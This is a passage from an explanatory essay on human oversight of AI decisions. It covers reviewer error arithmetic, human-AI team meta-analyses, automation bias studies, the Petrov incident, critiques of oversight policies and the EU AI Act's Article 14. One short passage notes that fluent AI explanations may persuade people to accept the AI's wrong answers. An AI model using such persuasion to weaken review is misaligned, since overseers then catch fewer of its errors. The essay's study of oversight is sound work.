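| Catches 90%, overturns 3% | 5 | 28.5 | 3.35% |
| Catches 60%, overturns 1% | 20 | 9.5 | 2.95% |
| Catches 90%, overturns 1% | 5 | 9.5 | 1.45% |
| Catches 20%, overturns 3% | 40 | 28.5 | 6.85% |

Overturning fewer right answers would improve this reviewer's results more than catching more errors would, because the system is right far more often than it is wrong. The last row describes a reviewer who tends to get the same cases wrong as the system. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors in general may catch only 20% of this system's errors if the same smudges and forgeries lead both to the wrong answer, and the check then does more harm than good.

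If the system's error rate is e, and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors and overturns a share f of the right answers, the check reduces total error only when

e > f / (c + f).

The threshold for the first reviewer is 0.03/0.63, or about 4.8%. If the system's error rate is lower than that, this reviewer makes the results worse.

The check can look much better when mistakes are weighted by the harm they do. Suppose the system has recommended boarding 1,000 ships, 50 of them innocent, and the same reviewer can veto a boarding but can't order one. If letting a guilty ship go does 1 unit of harm and boarding an innocent one does 10, the harm without a reviewer is 500 units. With the reviewer, 20 innocent ships are still boarded and an average of 28.5 guilty ones are let go, so the harm is 228.5 units. The reviewer cuts the harm by more than half, even though the number of mistakes only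 falls from 50 to 48.5.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI system, whichever did better alone.

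The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
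| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to overrule the machine. This hypothesis fits the arithmetic of review. If it is right, a human check works worst on tasks where machines most clearly outperform people.

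A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It drew on 420 papers and again found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combinations did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, so more general models have not removed the problem so far.

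The new analysis casts some doubt on the gains from pairing AI with people who are better at the task. Combinations beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was better, but not when the people were. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Neither analysis tested military review directly. The experiments varied widely, and an average over hotel reviews, birds and medical images can't predict how well an intelligence officer would do. Comparing the pair with whichever of the two does better alone is also a demanding test, because an agency may not know in advance which one that is. Still, the results are strong evidence against assuming that a person and a machine together must do better than either alone.

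### Why people accept a machine's answer

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can lead to. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation, as when an officer boards an innocent ship on a chatbot's advice. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an officer ignores a suspicious ship because the chatbot didn't flag it.

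One likely cause of the bias is that checking takes effort, and a machine that is usually right makes the effort seem unnecessary. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Organisations can also encourage the bias. Established practice with Patriot missile systems had been to rely on the automated settings, and in 2003 faults in the systems' automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

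Stress and lack of time probably make people defer more to an AI system. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, says so in an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, though he doesn't name the studies he relies on. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) provides some direct evidence from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

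Each person used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

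People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points with an AI adviser and about 4 points with a human one. Difficulty therefore made people rely more on advice from both. People who had done badly during practice also changed their answers more often. Describing the AI as well tested made a surprisingly small difference of less than 2 points.

The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was highest, at 25%, among people with a moderate background in AI, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But many respondents had good reason to take advice, because they got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 right in practice, hardly better than guessing.

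### Officer cadets and the wider public

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public of a similar age. In rounds where the correct answer was visible, the cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Among rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

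Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets did respond more sensibly to information about the adviser, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because nobody had the chance to notice something the adviser had failed to mention.

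The study's figure for how often people rejected correct advice, about 45% of rounds in both groups, is probably too high. If it were right, distrust would be a much bigger problem than excessive trust. According to the paper, the figure covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person, but the total of 516 cadet rounds is about what one would expect if it covered all the easier rounds with AI advice. In that case, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The same problem would make the figures for following wrong advice too low.

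Distrusting a system when it is correct can be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### What Stanislav Petrov knew

The best-known case for a human check is an incident on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when the computers reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, followed by four more. Soviet strategy called for an immediate counter-attack if such a warning was confirmed. Petrov judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack, though accounts differ on exactly what he told his superiors. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that the satellites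 had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

Petrov had no better view of the sky than the computers did, but he knew three things that they did not take into account. He believed that a real American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He knew that the warning system was new and had doubts about it. And ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, had found nothing after several minutes. (The radar couldn't see beyond the horizon, so its silence was weak evidence at first.)

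Petrov's decision is a strong example of a person using wider knowledge to catch an error that a narrow system could not recognise. A single case can't show how often people manage this. Petrov is famous because he was right, and an officer with different training might have passed the warning on. If the attack had been real but unusually small, the same reasoning would have led him to the wrong conclusion. A more general system might also have known that first strikes are large and that radar should confirm them, so the case doesn't prove that only a person could have made this judgement.

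*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) contrasts Petrov with the analyst in the Chinese ship incident, who was also a human in the loop but passed the error on. Other people later stopped the operation, so the incident is evidence that a human check can fail and that a later one can work.

### How oversight rules can protect bad systems

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require or recommend such oversight, including for algorithms that advise judges on bail. He argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the oversight. Second, the policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because officials can promise that a person will correct any mistakes.

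The second flaw would make a useless check worse than no check. Suppose a court would refuse to buy an algorithm that is wrong a third of the time, but agrees once the seller promises that a judge will review every result. If the judge almost always follows the algorithm, its mistakes affect defendants who would otherwise never have encountered it. When a mistake is discovered, the court and the seller can also blame the judge. Green says policies that require human review let buyers and sellers shift responsibility onto the people who operate the system. There is a similar dispute about who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

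Keating relays a report by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues say the early reporting was probably incorrect in claiming that operators had only seconds to decide, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, more careful operators would not have solved the problem, because the commanders had set the standard.

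Green proposes instead that institutions justify an algorithm and its human check in writing before using them. An agency would have to explain why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the proposed check works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public and its representatives would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could use the algorithm. Intelligence agencies could hardly publish such a document in full, but a legislature's oversight committee or an independent inspector could examine it in secret.

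Green's evidence is a reason to distrust untested checks, but not to give machines full control, which he also opposes. The first flaw he identifies is compatible with the finding that people usually do better with AI than without it, because a good algorithm can improve a judge's decisions on average even if the judge catches few of its errors.

### Designing a check that works

Supporters of human oversight can reply that many checks fail because they are badly designed. To check a machine's output well, a person needs enough time, access to the original sources, authority to refuse and, ideally, evidence the machine has not already processed. Petrov had at least some of each. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective measures against automation bias encourage people to verify the output independently.

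Suppose the system and an officer each answer the same yes-or-no question about every manifest, and the officer doesn't see the system's answer. The system is wrong in 5% of cases, the officer in 10%, and their errors are independent. Both are then wrong in 0.5% of cases, and they disagree in 14%. If a senior officer settles 90% of the disagreements correctly, the total error rate is 0.5% + 1.4%, or 1.9%. That is much lower than 4.85%, even though neither the system nor the first officer is especially accurate.

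The officer's check helps less if the officer and the system misread the same documents. If the officer also misreads half of the manifests that the system gets wrong, both are wrong in 2.5% of cases, and the total error rises to 3.5%. A forged manifest could mislead any number of careful readers, so the officer also needs another kind of evidence, such as a record of what the port loaded.

More staff can provide some of the time needed for human review. Spending ten minutes on each of the roughly 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran would have taken 167 hours of work, or about seven people on duty around the clock. That seems feasible, though ten minutes may not be enough to discover that a map is out of date. Review is harder when the enemy controls the timing, as when a missile is minutes from a ship.

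An officer's authority to refuse is of little use if refusing ruins his career. Petrov received praise at first, but his superiors then reprimanded him over his paperwork and never gave him the reward they had promised. He said that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty warning system.

An agency can also measure how well its check works by planting known errors among the real cases. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100 planted errors, their true success rate on errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. This takes far fewer cases than measuring the rare failures of a good system. But the planted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones.

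Sometimes it is safer for the person not to intervene. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote both aircraft studies, gives an example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025). The flight manual for the F/A-18 fighter tells pilots to monitor a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier closely but not touch the controls, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Like Green, Kahn thinks simply putting a human in the loop gives a false sense of security. She is more hopeful that armed forces can manage the risk through testing, training and doctrine, since they control their users more closely than most organisations do.

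### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in policing, justice and medicine. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

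- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system; and
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each wrongly accepts 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 16%. The rule has a large exception, because EU or national lawmakers can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate.

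According to an online edition of *Article 14*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not govern a decision to board a ship.

Article 14 addresses some of the weaknesses Green identified, since it mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to reject the system's output. But being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily remove it, and the article doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily address. A developer could provide a stop button,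 a manual and a warning about automation bias without showing that overseers use them in time.

### How a better system changes the check

If a new architecture cut the system's error rate from 5% to 1%, the first reviewer would raise it back to about 3.4%. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer would catch 60% of the 10 errors, leaving 4, but would also overturn 3% of the 990 right answers, adding about 30 errors. The reviewer would probably learn to trust the system and overturn less, which would preserve more right answers but catch fewer errors.

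A very reliable system also gives reviewers little practice at catching errors. An officer who checks 20 manifests a day sees an error about once a day if the system is wrong 5% of the time, but only about once every 50 working days if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) relays an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people's attention and skills fade.

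Lyell and Coiera's review supports part of this argument, since it found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems. The claim that officers will lose their skills is more speculative, and Pfaff notes that the evidence about attention is nuanced. The conclusion that the more reliable system is more dangerous also doesn't follow for ordinary errors. If a system has a 5% error rate and its reviewer catches 60% of the errors, 2% get through, compared with 0.1% for a system that has a 0.1% error rate and a reviewer who catches none. The more reliable system is more dangerous only if conditions change, for instance because smugglers find a new method, and nobody is alert enough to notice.

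More general systems can also explain their answers fluently, which might help people judge those answers or simply persuade people to accept them. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to combined performance. The 2026 one linked explanations to larger improvements over people working alone, but this link came from exploratory comparisons between experiments, so the explanations may not have caused the improvement.

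Explanations could make people more accurate overall even as they catch fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. If people accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, they are correct 76% of the time. Now suppose fluent explanations raise those acceptance rates to 90% and 60%. People are then correct 80% of the time, but they catch only 40% of the AI's errors instead of 60%. To find out whether explanations weaken oversight, researchers therefore have to report results for right and wrong answers separately.

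A better system could also make human review more effective by identifying its own doubtful cases. Suppose it is still wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, but 80% of its errors fall among the 100 answers in which it has least confidence. The first reviewer could check only those 100, a tenth of the work, and would catch 24 of the 40 errors and spoil about 2 of the 60 right answers. Total error would fall to about 2.8%. On one of Rabanser and colleagues' two benchmarks, though, models had not become better at identifying their doubtful answers. A reviewer who checked only those answers would also never see a forgery that the system accepted with complete confidence.
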